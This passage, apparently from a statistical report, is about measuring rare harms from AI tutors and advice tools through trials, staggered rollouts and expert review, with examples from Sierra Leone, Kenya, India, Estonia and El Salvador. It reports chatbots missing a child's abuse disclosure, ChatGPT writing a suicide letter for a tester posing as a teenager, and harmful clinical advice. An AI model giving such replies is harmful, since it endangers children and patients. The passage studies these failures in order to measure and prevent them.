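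The trial was probably quite safe for the pupils, partly because they shared a device in pairs while the teacher walked round the room, and few children would confide in a chatbot with a classmate reading along. The same arrangement makes the trial a poor guide to what happens when a pupil uses Gemini alone at night. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November, after about two thirds of the messages, so even a thorough search for harmful replies would have given a result for a mixture of two models.

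The researchers did not check whether any of the 871 pupils in the Gemini classrooms had come to serious harm, so the trial sets no upper limit on the rate of such harm. Even if they had checked every pupil and found no cases, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 290.

Smaller trials have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial of Medly, a science tutor, with 929 pupils in English schools. Scores rose by 0.33 standard deviations, but 285 pupils never took the final test and the paper reports no safety outcome. The researchers suggest running many quick trials as the software changes and combining the results. This could also help detect rare harms if every trial recorded them in the same way. In this trial, 332 Medly users completed the study, so it would take about 90 trials of this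 size to reach the 30,000 users needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 10,000.

### Trials can detect a tutor that lowers grades

The University of Maryland's provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test an AI study assistant before the university gave it to all 40,000 of its students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors, who had 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without the assistant for a term. Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Students with the assistant also took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes.

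A loss of that size is easy to detect, since the usual formula requires only about 115 students per group, before allowing for students sharing instructors. It is less clear that the assistant caused the loss. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If it affected only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

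The assistant may have affected the other students indirectly, for example if instructors changed how they taught once they had it. With so few instructors, one group could also easily have ended up with more of the strict graders by chance. When Liu and colleagues included all the courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations and no longer significant at the 5% level. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The trial is a good reason not to expect a benefit from simply switching such an assistant on, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

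An earlier trial in a Turkish high school provides stronger evidence of a learning loss. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave some of about 1,000 pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Those pupils solved more of the practice problems, but in an exam without GPT-4 they scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The researchers detected the loss only because they also tested pupils without the tool, as practice scores alone would have shown an improvement.

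The design of the tool seems to matter a lot. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to build AI tools for their own classes, and learning improved among 7,200 students. The trial was large for education research, but the instructors built many different tools, so even if no student was harmed, the total of 7,200 would not give an upper limit on the rate of harm from any one tool.

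An average can also hide a learning loss in part of the group. In Sierra Leone, grade 8 scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 scores fell by 0.078. There were only 16 grade 7 classrooms, so the fall is less certain than its reported statistical significance suggests. Still, a ministry planning to use Gemini with younger pupils should want to know about it. Ghahramani mentions in the announcement that stronger pupils gained more, but not that grade 7 scores may have fallen.

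### Harms that leave test scores unchanged

Children seldom report abuse directly. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) gives the example of a girl who asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes. She mentions that her arm hurts from the night before because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes, but the chatbot only helps with the homework.

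The tutor's reply might be accurate, friendly and free of anything that a reviewer would call harmful. The paper audited 17 sets of categories that developers and researchers use to define unsafe content, and none had a category for a user who discloses that someone else is harming them. A reviewer who checked the LearnLM drafts for "harmful or risky content" could also have missed such a case. The danger lies in what the tutor fails to do, which a reviewer can see only by reading the child's message as well as the reply.

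Chatbots differ in how they handle children's messages about possible harm. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts compared pairs of chatbot replies to invented messages from children. In one message, a child's stomach hurts all the time and the parents don't believe in doctors. Only one of the two replies suggested talking to a trusted adult. In another, a child described an age-inappropriate relationship, and only one reply recognised the harm. These comparisons help experts work out what a good reply looks like, but they don't show how often chatbots give a bad one.

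Two tests by campaigning organisations come closer to measuring a rate. In 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-olds and other teenagers in crisis got harmful advice from ChatGPT about half the time (Education Week, 2025). It told one supposed 13-year-old how to hide being drunk at school and wrote a suicide letter for another teenager. OpenAI has since released newer models and, in August 2026, a version for teenagers with a study mode and alerts for parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) found that the teenage version refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, no parent received an alert.

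Testers deliberately look for failures, so ordinary pupils will encounter them less often than these results suggest. School tutors may also have stricter settings than ChatGPT. But many pupils use ChatGPT at school. It accounted for 42% of the conversations in *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days*, a 2026 analysis by Securly, which sells monitoring software to US schools.

Dependence on a tutor is harder to define. If it means that pupils can no longer do the work alone, an exam without the tool will detect it, as one did in Turkey. Emotional dependence has to be measured differently. eMarketer's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students* cites a survey by the safety company Linewize, in which 45% of school leaders had seen pupils become emotionally attached to chatbots and 60% of US educators said that pupils were confiding in AI instead of teachers, counsellors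 or parents. These figures are based on staff impressions, and a school leader who has seen one attached pupil counts the same as one who has seen fifty. Researchers could ask pupils in both groups of a trial whom they talk to when something is wrong.

### How many disclosures to expect from 1,000 pupils

Education Week (2026) reported that Securly's software flagged about 1 in 50 conversations as a possible sign of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. The data cover 1,196,304 conversations by 116,950 pupils over 80 days, or about ten each. At these rates, 1,000 pupils would produce roughly 205 flagged conversations in 80 days.

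Many of the flags will be false alarms, since software that scans for words about violence may react to an essay on *Macbeth*. A second figure from the company is much lower. Its staff escalated 71,000 cases among 13.8 million pupils, or about five per 1,000 (Securly, 2026). That count covers everything pupils do online, including searches and email, so only some of the cases would have involved a chatbot. But it leaves out pupils whose remarks the software never flagged, and the software could easily miss an aside about a sore arm.

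If half of the 1,000 pupils in a trial have the tutor, the expected number of disclosures therefore ranges from two or three to about a hundred. The number is probably nearer the low end for a maths tutor pupils use in class, and higher for one they use alone at home. Either way, disclosures are far more common than one in 10,000, so researchers could study how a tutor responds to them in a trial of ordinary size.

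The trial could provide little information about how often the tutor mishandles disclosures, because the n in the rule of three is then the number of disclosures, not the number of pupils. The table shows what a record with no errors would establish if all 1,000 pupils used the tutor. The middle row assumes, only for illustration, that one flag in ten is a real disclosure.

| If disclosures are as common as | Expected among 1,000 users | Highest plausible share mishandled if the tutor handles all of them well |
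|---|---|---|
| Securly's automatic flags | 205 | 1.5% |
| One in ten of those flags | 20 | 14% |
| Cases that Securly's staff escalate | 5 | 45% |

In a trial with only five disclosures, a tutor that mishandles nearly half of all disclosures could still handle all five correctly. Researchers can test the tutor on many more invented disclosures without putting any child at risk, but children may phrase things in ways the testers don't think of.

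Serious harm is much rarer than a bad reply. Suppose that five pupils in 1,000 disclose something serious, that the tutor mishandles one disclosure in ten, and that one mishandled disclosure in 20 leads to an injury that a good reply would have prevented. The tutor would then seriously harm one pupil in 40,000. A trial with 500 pupils would have about a 1% chance of including one of them, while a rollout to a million would harm about 25.

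Researchers could also compare how many pupils in each group tell staff about abuse or self-harm, which schools often record already. But a lower number in the tutor group would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer pupils were in trouble or that more of them had told the AI tutor instead. The trial would also have to be large. If 20 pupils in 1,000 normally tell staff and the tutor reduces that to 15, detecting the change would take nearly 11,000 pupils per group, and more after allowing for similarities between pupils at the same school.

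A trial team that reads the conversations must also decide what to do when it finds a child in danger. In Sierra Leone, the researchers removed personal information before they analysed the messages. Pupils also shared devices, so the researchers could not match conversations to individual pupils' test scores. This protected privacy, but a researcher who found a disclosure months later might have had no way to find the child. To avoid this, someone at the school who knows the pupils has to see worrying messages within a day or so, while the researchers receive only an anonymous count of them.

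## Staggered rollouts

When an AI tutor is rolled out to a million pupils, rare harms will occur that a trial would probably miss. But if every pupil gets the tutor on the same day, there is no group without it for comparison. Releasing it in waves partly solves this problem, because the pupils still waiting show how often the same harms happen without the tutor.

### How waves create a comparison group

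In this diagram, a ministry releases a tool to five groups of districts, one group a month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | tool | tool | tool | tool | tool |
| Wave 2 | waiting | tool | tool | tool | tool |
| Wave 3 | waiting | waiting | tool | tool | tool |
| Wave 4 | waiting | waiting | waiting | tool | tool |
| Wave 5 | waiting | waiting | waiting | waiting | tool |

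Reading down a column compares different districts in the same month, while reading along a row compares the same districts before and after they get the tool. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) calls these vertical and horizontal comparisons.

If a lottery decides the order in which groups get the tool, the rollout is a stepped-wedge trial. The main assumption is that the waves differ only by chance, so without the tool they would all have had about the same rate of harm in any given month. The vertical comparison, between waves with and without the tool in the same month, relies on little else. The horizontal comparison, between the same wave before and after it gets the tool, also needs an estimate of how the rate would have changed over time without the tool.

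The order of a rollout is often not random. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a hospital study whose investigators considered randomising the order of the wards but decided against it for ethical and logistical reasons. A ministry may start with the districts that have the best internet connections. Those districts probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so a vertical comparison, between districts that have the tool and districts still waiting for it, could mislead.

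Analysts then usually apply difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose pesticide poisonings rise from 8 to 14 per million in the districts that get a farm app, and from 12 to 15 per million in the districts still waiting. The estimated effect of the app is (14 − 8) − (15 − 12), or 3 extra poisonings per million. Comparing only the later rates, 14 and 15, would make the app look slightly protective.

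The main assumption is parallel trends. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) defines this as the assumption that the average outcomes of the two groups would have moved in parallel if neither had got the tool. Analysts can check whether the trends were parallel before the release, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. If the ministry started with districts where farmers were just taking up a crop that needs more spraying, poisonings there would have risen faster even without the app, and analysts would wrongly attribute the extra poisonings to it.

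A lottery also makes the estimate more precise. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), which uses a police training programme with random start dates as its example, considers estimates of the form

later difference − β × earlier difference

Setting β to 1 gives difference-in-differences, which subtracts the whole earlier difference between the two groups, and setting it to 0 gives a plain comparison. If the timing is random, every value of β gives the right answer on average, so analysts can choose the one with the least noise. For a rare harm, that value is often close to 0, because the few cases in one month hardly predict the number in the next. If the timing isn't random, analysts have to set β to 1, which adds the noise in the earlier difference to the estimate.

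### A malaria vaccine given to 650,000 children

Staggered rollouts can be far larger than trials because someone else is already paying to deliver the tool. The Penda team had to enrol every patient and phone each one twice. In a rollout, evaluators may need only each district's hospital or death records and the date it got the tool.

The rollout of the malaria vaccine RTS,S shows what staggering can achieve. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports that in an earlier trial with 8,922 children, 11 and 10 children in the two vaccinated groups got meningitis, compared with one in the equally large comparison group. Cerebral malaria and deaths among girls were also more common with the vaccine. Nobody could explain these differences, and they may have been due to chance.

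The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore recommended a large pilot before wider use. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided their pilot regions into 158 areas and drew lots to decide which would introduce the vaccine in 2019 and which would wait. Within two years, 652,673 children had received at least one dose.

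The main outcomes included the possible harms seen in the earlier trial. The researchers calculated in advance how many cases they needed for a 90% chance of detecting each harm if it was as large as it had seemed in that trial. They allowed for children in the vaccine areas who would miss their doses and for children elsewhere who would get them. They expected to have enough cases after 24 months, and planned the safety analysis for then.

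Hospital admissions for meningitis were 0.63 times as common in the vaccine areas (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.79), and those for cerebral malaria were 1.03 times as common (0.61 to 1.74). These results nearly rule out the roughly tenfold increase in meningitis that the earlier trial had suggested, but they are compatible with a 50% increase. The intervals are wide despite the large number of children because the researchers counted meningitis cases only at the 18 hospitals they had equipped to diagnose it. The precision of a rollout study depends on the number of recorded cases, which can be very small even for an AI tool with millions of users.

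Asante and colleagues also compared admissions among children who were the wrong age for the vaccine. If hospitals in the vaccine areas admitted more patients overall, admissions would rise among those children too, and the analysis would adjust for the increase. Evaluators of a farm app could likewise use poisonings among growers of crops that the app doesn't cover as a comparison.

### Five million users in five monthly waves

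Suppose a farm app goes out to five million people in random order, a million a month, as the diagram shows. Each month, its advice causes one extra serious poisoning per 50,000 users, or 20 per million. During the first four months, some people have the app and others are waiting for it. Those months total 10 million person-months with the app (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) and 10 million without it (4 + 3 + 2 + 1).

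The evaluator first counts hospital admissions for any reason, which happen to one person in 2,000 each month, or 500 per million. With the app the rate is 520. If n1 million people have the app in a given month and n0 million are waiting, the difference between their rates has a variance of about

520/n1 + 500/n0

This gives 645, 427, 423 and 630 for the four months. The evaluator averages the four monthly differences, giving more weight to the months with smaller variances. The standard error of that average is

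1/√(1/645 + 1/427 + 1/423 + 1/630) ≈ 11.3 per million

The expected difference of 20 is about 1.8 standard errors (a z-score of 1.8). The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the evaluator has only about a 43% chance of getting a significant result.

If the evaluator counts only poisonings by products the app recommends, the monthly rate is 10 per million people without the app and 30 per million with it. The standard error falls to 2.2 per million, and the z-score is about 9.

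| Outcome counted | Monthly background rate | Expected cases without the app | Expected cases with the app | z-score | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hospital admission | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Specific poisoning | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300 | 9 | almost 100% |

To get a z-score of 9 by counting all admissions, the evaluator would need more than 130 million users. Defining the outcome narrowly therefore helps as much as making the rollout about 27 times larger, but the evaluator has to think of the harm in advance. An evaluator who counts only poisonings will not notice that the app's advice is also killing cattle. It therefore makes sense to track several narrow outcomes, along with total admissions and deaths in case there is a large, unexpected harm.

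The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that everyone in a wave uses the app and that hospitals identify every poisoning. If only one in five people uses the app, the z-score for poisonings falls from 9 to 2.3. If hospitals also identify only half of the poisonings, it falls to 1.6, which is lower than the original z-score for all admissions.

The calculation also treats people as independent, although neighbours share pests, dealers and wrong answers. A design effect of 2 would reduce the z-scores to about 6.5 and 1.3. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues point out that a stepped-wedge trial can need fewer groups than an ordinary cluster-randomised trial when people in the same group are very similar, because each group also serves as its own comparison. That helps if some districts always have more poisonings than others, but not if a wrong answer about one pest causes a sudden cluster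 of poisonings.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a lottery decided the rollout order. If the ministry chose the order and the evaluator has to subtract an equally noisy difference from an earlier period, the chance of detecting the extra admissions falls from 43% to about 24%.

### Seasons, other chatbots and late harms

*Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains that in a staggered rollout, the data from people without the tool come, on average, from earlier dates than the data from people with it. Anything else that changes over those months can look like an effect of the tool. Suppose the app is harmless but admissions rise by 5% a month as the rainy season sets in. An evaluator who added up the four months would find about 5,519 admissions with the app and 5,256 without it. That difference of about 263 is statistically significant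 and larger than the 200 admissions that the harmful app would cause.

Comparing people within each month avoids the mistake, but many researchers have not adjusted for time trends. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes cite a review in which 67% of published stepped-wedge trials had no such adjustment (*Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design*, 2016).

Epidemics are harder to deal with because they reach different districts at different times. When researchers debated how to test Ebola vaccines, some opposed a stepped-wedge trial because the number of infections and people's precautions were both changing quickly. A cholera outbreak that happened to start in the wave 1 districts would distort a comparison of hospital admissions in the same way, especially if each wave had only a few large districts.

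People waiting for an official tool may already be using a public chatbot. In Estonia, 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning by early 2024, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), almost two years before the national app reached them. If half the people waiting for the farm app used a public chatbot that gave the same bad advice, the z-score for poisonings would fall from 9 to 4.

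Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. A ministry deciding whether to offer its own app wants to know if the app is more dangerous than what people would use instead, and the comparison measures that. But if both are equally dangerous, the evaluator will find no difference, and the ministry may conclude that AI advice is harmless.

Preparing for a rollout can also blur the comparison. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that groups in a stepped-wedge trial ideally wouldn't know when their turn will come, but they often want to know so that they can prepare. Estonian teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about five months before their students got the app, so lessons may have changed before students had it.

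Monthly waves are poorly suited to detecting harms that take time to appear. If a poisoning always followed the advice by two months, only advice given in months 1 and 2 could lead to a case while anyone was still waiting for access. Those two months account for 3 million of the 10 million user-months. Harm from a missed cancer or a growing debt would probably not show up before the rollout ended.

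From month 5 everyone has the app, so there is no comparison group. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues advise basing the main analysis on the period when some groups have the intervention and others don't, because afterwards its effect is hard to separate from other changes. The simplest remedy is to delay the last wave. A six-month delay would raise the chance of detecting the extra hospital admissions from 43% to about 75%, but it would keep a million people waiting. The African vaccine pilots planned 46 months of follow-up.

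### When the provider changes the model

Suppose the provider replaces the app's model for everyone at the start of month 3. The first two months then provide evidence about the old version and the next two about the new one. For hospital admissions, the chance of detecting a harm caused by only one of the versions falls from 43% to about 24%. If the new model arrives in month 5 instead, no comparison group is left to test it against.

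All users had the old version in months 1 and 2 and the new one in months 3 and 4, so if a before-and-after comparison shows a rise in poisonings, the cause could be the new model or the start of the spraying season. Google changed models during the Sierra Leone trial, which created the same difficulty.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping participants on the same model version throughout a study. This is reasonable for a trial of a few weeks, but in a rollout to millions it could mean leaving a known fault uncorrected for months to keep the data clean, which would be hard to defend.

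Harrison and colleagues argue that not every software update creates an entirely new intervention. A tutor's underlying model may change while its way of teaching stays much the same, so results for one version remain informative about the next. This argument is convincing for average test scores but much less so for rare harms, which may depend on how a particular model responds to an unusual question. The absence of recorded harms with the old model is therefore only limited reassurance about the new one.

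A better solution is to release the update in waves. The provider could give the new model to a randomly chosen tenth of its users for a month while the rest kept the old one. With five million users, if the new model raised poisonings from 10 to 30 per million, this comparison would have about a 72% chance of detecting the increase. No one has to go without the app, and the provider can repeat the comparison with every update. However, it shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one, so it would miss any harm that both cause equally.

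### National rollouts in India, Estonia and El Salvador

Three governments have released or are now releasing AI advice or tutoring tools nationally, and none appears to have used the order of release to look for serious harm.

In the largest rollout, India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive to about 38 million farmers in 13 states in May and June 2025. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by PxD, the non-profit that helped run the programme, describes a release to 9.45 million farmers in five states a year earlier. A wrong forecast could do serious damage because farmers who sow too early may lose their seedlings in a dry spell, and everyone in the area will have received the same message.

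PxD randomised only one part of the programme, in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 blocks (local administrative areas) got recorded phone calls as well as text messages, while those in 61 other blocks got only the texts. Since both groups received the forecast, the comparison can show what the calls added, but not whether farmers would have been better off without any forecast.

The survey asked about crop losses and their severity, which most studies of AI advice don't do, but it covered only 2,058 farmers. If 10% of farmers without calls lost a crop, the share among farmers with calls would have to reach about 14% for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Accounting for similarities between farmers in the same block would raise that threshold. An increase of four percentage points across 38 million farmers would mean about 1.5 million more farmers losing a crop.

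The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the 2025 forecast was accurate, so the season provides little evidence about what happens when the forecast is wrong. The model may also change between rollouts. The 2025 system blended NeuralGCM, an AI weather model, with a European one and 125 years of Indian rainfall records, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* reports that a later programme in the state of Telangana uses a model developed by three Indian research bodies, which could make quite different mistakes.

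Estonia released its school app in waves, by grade and type of school. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research planned to start with grades 10 and 11 in 2025 and add vocational schools and the new grade 10 in 2026, according to *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. Vocational students differ from other students in many ways, so they are a poor comparison group. Apolitical reports that the government included all the upper secondary schools from the start so that every student would have the same access.

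A lottery among the 154 schools would have helped measure learning, but not rare harm. If half of the 20,000 students had got the app a term early, a harm that affected one in 10,000 users that term would have produced one case on average. The randomised trial at the University of Tartu has the same limitation. The app can detect warning signs in a conversation and direct the student to support services. The programme could count how often this happens, but the count would omit any signs the app missed. None of the 12 risks in AI Leap's overview is specifically about a student in danger, though one concerns students withdrawing from contact with other people.

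El Salvador is large enough for a lottery to be more useful. Its programme began with ten schools in 2024, had reached 1,000 by October 2026, and aims to benefit about 500,000 students (Estrategia & Negocios, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje*, 2026). President Bukele says it will reach every public school within 18 months (Minero, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, 2026).

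The government has publicised test results from the pilot schools, where reading, maths and science scores were close to the German and Swedish averages. It did not choose those schools at random. In Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), Bukele explains that they already had suitable buildings, internet connections, and staff and families willing to take part, and he acknowledges that this affects the results. He argues that the government can create the same conditions elsewhere, but it may find it harder to make staff and families willing to take part than to install internet connections.

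Difference-in-differences would be better than a comparison with Germany, but schools that are keen to take part may already have been improving faster than others. Even a perfect comparison would show the effect of the whole programme, not of the AI tutors alone. If the comparison showed more cases of self-harm, someone would still have to read the conversations to find out whether a chatbot had played a part.

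### Setting a limit for each wave

A staged release can also limit how many people a dangerous tool harms. Before the first wave, the ministry decides the highest rate of harm it will accept, and the next wave starts only if the data so far rule out a higher rate.

The rule of three shows how fast a rollout can safely grow when investigators can trace harms to the advice without a comparison group. If nobody has been harmed so far, up to about 3g people could still be harmed in a next wave g times as large. If the rollout grows tenfold each time, from 3,000 users to 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million, up to about 30 people could be harmed in each new wave. Doubling lowers that number to about six, but takes ten steps instead of three to reach 3 million.

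For harms that also happen without the tool, the limit depends on the comparison between people who have the tool and those still waiting for it. For the five million farmers, the next table gives the largest monthly excess that would still be plausible, with 95% confidence, if both groups had the same rate of harm so far.

| Data up to the end of | Excess hospital admissions per million users | Excess poisonings per million users |
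|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 41 | 5.8 |
| Month 2 | 26 | 3.7 |
| Month 3 | 21 | 2.9 |
| Month 4 | 18 | 2.6 |

If the ministry's limit is 20 extra cases per million, admissions data can't rule out a higher rate until four of the five waves have the app. Poisoning data can rule it out after the first wave. For the app in the example, one month of poisoning data from the first wave would have about a 94% chance of revealing the harm. By then the app would have caused about 20 poisonings, compared with about 100 if all five million people had received it at once.

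But the limit can't be too strict. Even a harmless app will seem slightly worse than no app about half the time, and with a limit of 5.8 poisonings per million it would fail the first check about that often. For it to have an 80% chance of passing, the limit has to be about 8.8, which across five million users means accepting up to 44 poisonings a month. Checking after every wave also requires sequential tests, and monthly waves are too fast if hospitals take three months to report cases.

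The main objection to staggering a rollout is that waiting denies people the benefits. If the farm app prevented 20 poisonings per million users each month instead of causing them, releasing it in five waves would allow about 200 poisonings that an immediate release would have prevented. Children in areas without the malaria vaccine missed out on its benefits. In the areas that introduced it, hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32% and child deaths from causes other than injury fell by 9%.

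Researchers disagree about when such a delay is acceptable. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider the design particularly suitable when people expect an intervention to do more good than harm, since everyone eventually gets it. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues object that a delay solely for research requires real uncertainty about the intervention's effect. There is usually such uncertainty about a new AI tool, because even a trial that shows a clear average benefit leaves open whether the tool occasionally kills someone. This uncertainty justifies a short delay better than a long one, and the justification weakens as each wave passes without harm.

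Often, though, some people would have to wait even without the research. Brown and Lilford's other reason for using the design is that logistics or money may make it impossible to reach everyone at once. The malaria vaccine was in short supply, so many children would have had to wait anyway. A chatbot rollout can be delayed for other reasons. Schools need internet connections and trained teachers, and Estonia had to change the law before its students could use the app. When a rollout has to be staggered, choosing the order at random doesn't make the average wait any longer.

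A ministry may have good reasons to put some places first, such as the poorest districts, but it can still draw lots among equally poor districts. El Salvador's original plan covered more than 5,000 public schools, as Newsday reported, so about 4,000 were still waiting in October 2026. The government could draw lots among the waiting schools that already have a working internet connection without slowing the programme.

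## Expert review of answers and tests on written cases

Trials and staggered rollouts count people who have already come to harm, and they need very large numbers of users to detect a rare harm. Experts can instead read an AI tool's answers and count hazards, meaning answers that could lead to harm. Hazards are much more common than harms, and testers can look for them before the tool has any users. However, it is hard to work out how many people a given number of hazards would harm.

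### From a bad answer to a harmed patient

Suppose a health chatbot tells someone with a medical emergency that they can wait a day or two. This is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the condition needs. It seriously harms a user only if four things happen, so the rate of harm is

P(emergency) × P(bad answer) × P(user acts on it) × P(serious outcome)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose one user in 1,000 has an emergency when they ask, and the chatbot tells 52% of those users to wait. Of those told to wait, 30% follow the advice but would otherwise have gone to hospital in time, and the delay kills or permanently injures 10% of that group. The rate of harm is 0.001 × 0.52 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 16 per million users.

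The main strength of testing on written cases is that testers can write the emergencies themselves instead of waiting for 100,000 users to bring them. They need only about 100 emergencies to estimate the share of bad answers to within 10 percentage points. A study that counts only the harm would have to follow about 190,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing one case of it.

Of the four numbers, only the 52% comes from a study, a test of ChatGPT Health. A provider could estimate the share of emergencies from its chat logs. There is some evidence on whether people act on advice. About half of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's small sample had followed health advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 60% of people who got overcautious advice intended to follow it, and another in which 53% of patients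 the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. People may follow advice to stay at home more readily than advice to go to hospital, so none of these figures can simply replace the 30%.

The last step is the least certain, because one study in the review examined only 21 critical assessments. It found none in which a patient's safety had suffered, but with so few cases, the true share of such assessments that affect patient safety could still be as high as 13%.

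If each of the three guesses could be three times too high or too low, the true rate of harm could be anywhere from 0.6 to 420 per million. Measuring the chatbot's answers more precisely would hardly narrow that range, but it would help in comparing two versions of the same chatbot. If a new version gives half as many bad answers and people respond to its advice in the same way, it should cause about half as much harm, whatever the other three numbers are.

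### Harmful advice in 1,469 Kenyan consultations

Before the randomised trial in Kenya, Penda's clinics used an earlier version of AI Consult. Clinical officers had to click a button to get its advice, and one option produced several paragraphs from GPT-4o. In their record review, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan doctors assess 1,469 of these longer responses from July to September 2024, along with the officers' notes from before and after they received the advice.

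The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%). They considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. The most common problems were unsuitable medication and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis.

Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 cases (58%). The doctors also found safety concerns in the officers' own first notes for 547 patients, and the tool helped remove or reduce the risk for 118 of them (22%). The tool therefore made the notes safer more often than it made them more dangerous, but officers seemed more willing to follow its harmful advice than its good advice.

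That difference may be partly an artefact. When the researchers reviewed the 37 major cases again, they found that many were judgement calls. Most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually meant editing the notes.

The ratings also seem to conflict. The doctors judged 1,455 of the 1,469 responses to be wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses received that rating. One reviewer on the panel of about 30 raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

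Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice, but the researchers checked records rather than contacting patients, so they could have missed someone who went to another hospital. Even if they missed nobody, with only 67 patients the true share of such patients who come to harm could be as high as 4.4%. Officers adopted harmful advice in 4.6% of consultations, and multiplying the two percentages gives an upper limit of about 2 harmed patients per 1,000 consultations. The rule of three gives the same limit for 1,469 consultations without a harm. Splitting the problem into steps therefore adds no information about how often patients come to harm after officers adopt harmful advice, and researchers still have to follow the patients to find out.

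### Why Penda's own audit found nothing unsafe

Penda's quality team had already audited the tool's responses in 100 randomly selected cases, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The team scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding) and judged none unsafe. It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not rate the remaining one because the officer's notes had too little detail.

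If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be (1 − 0.078)^99, or about 0.0003, so luck is a very poor explanation for finding none.

A change in the tool is also an unlikely explanation. Both studies covered the version with the button. The audit took place early in its deployment, which began in February 2024, and *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that Penda made only one change during the later review period, adding a type of response, which the review excluded. The audit may have covered an older model, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but an older model would probably not have given safer advice.

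The two groups also rated responses differently. Penda's team gave each response one overall score, so a response with one dangerous line among much good advice could still get a 4. The doctors in the later review had to answer a separate question about harmful recommendations. If Penda's team would have objected only to what those doctors called major concerns (2.5% of responses), the chance of finding none in 99 responses would be about 8%, which is less surprising. But Penda's examples of a harmful response included encouraging unnecessary tests, so its team should have caught some minor problems too.

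The choice of reviewers may matter just as much. Penda's staff were judging their own organisation's tool, while most of the later reviewers were doctors hired for the task. Having both groups score the same 100 records would have shown how much of the gap came from the reviewers.

Replacing doctors with an AI reviewer can also change the result. In a later study of 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues compared officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors found 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it, but GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. An AI reviewer can read many more records than a doctor, but if it comes from the same company as the tool's model, it might miss the same errors.

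In the randomised trial, which tested a redesigned version, officers fully followed 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed and partly followed 573. The panel judged 4.2% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, compared with 7.8% in the record review. This difference doesn't show that the tool improved, because the record review panel assessed long responses, while the trial panel assessed short warnings about problems the tool had already classed as critical.

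### ChatGPT Health and two illnesses

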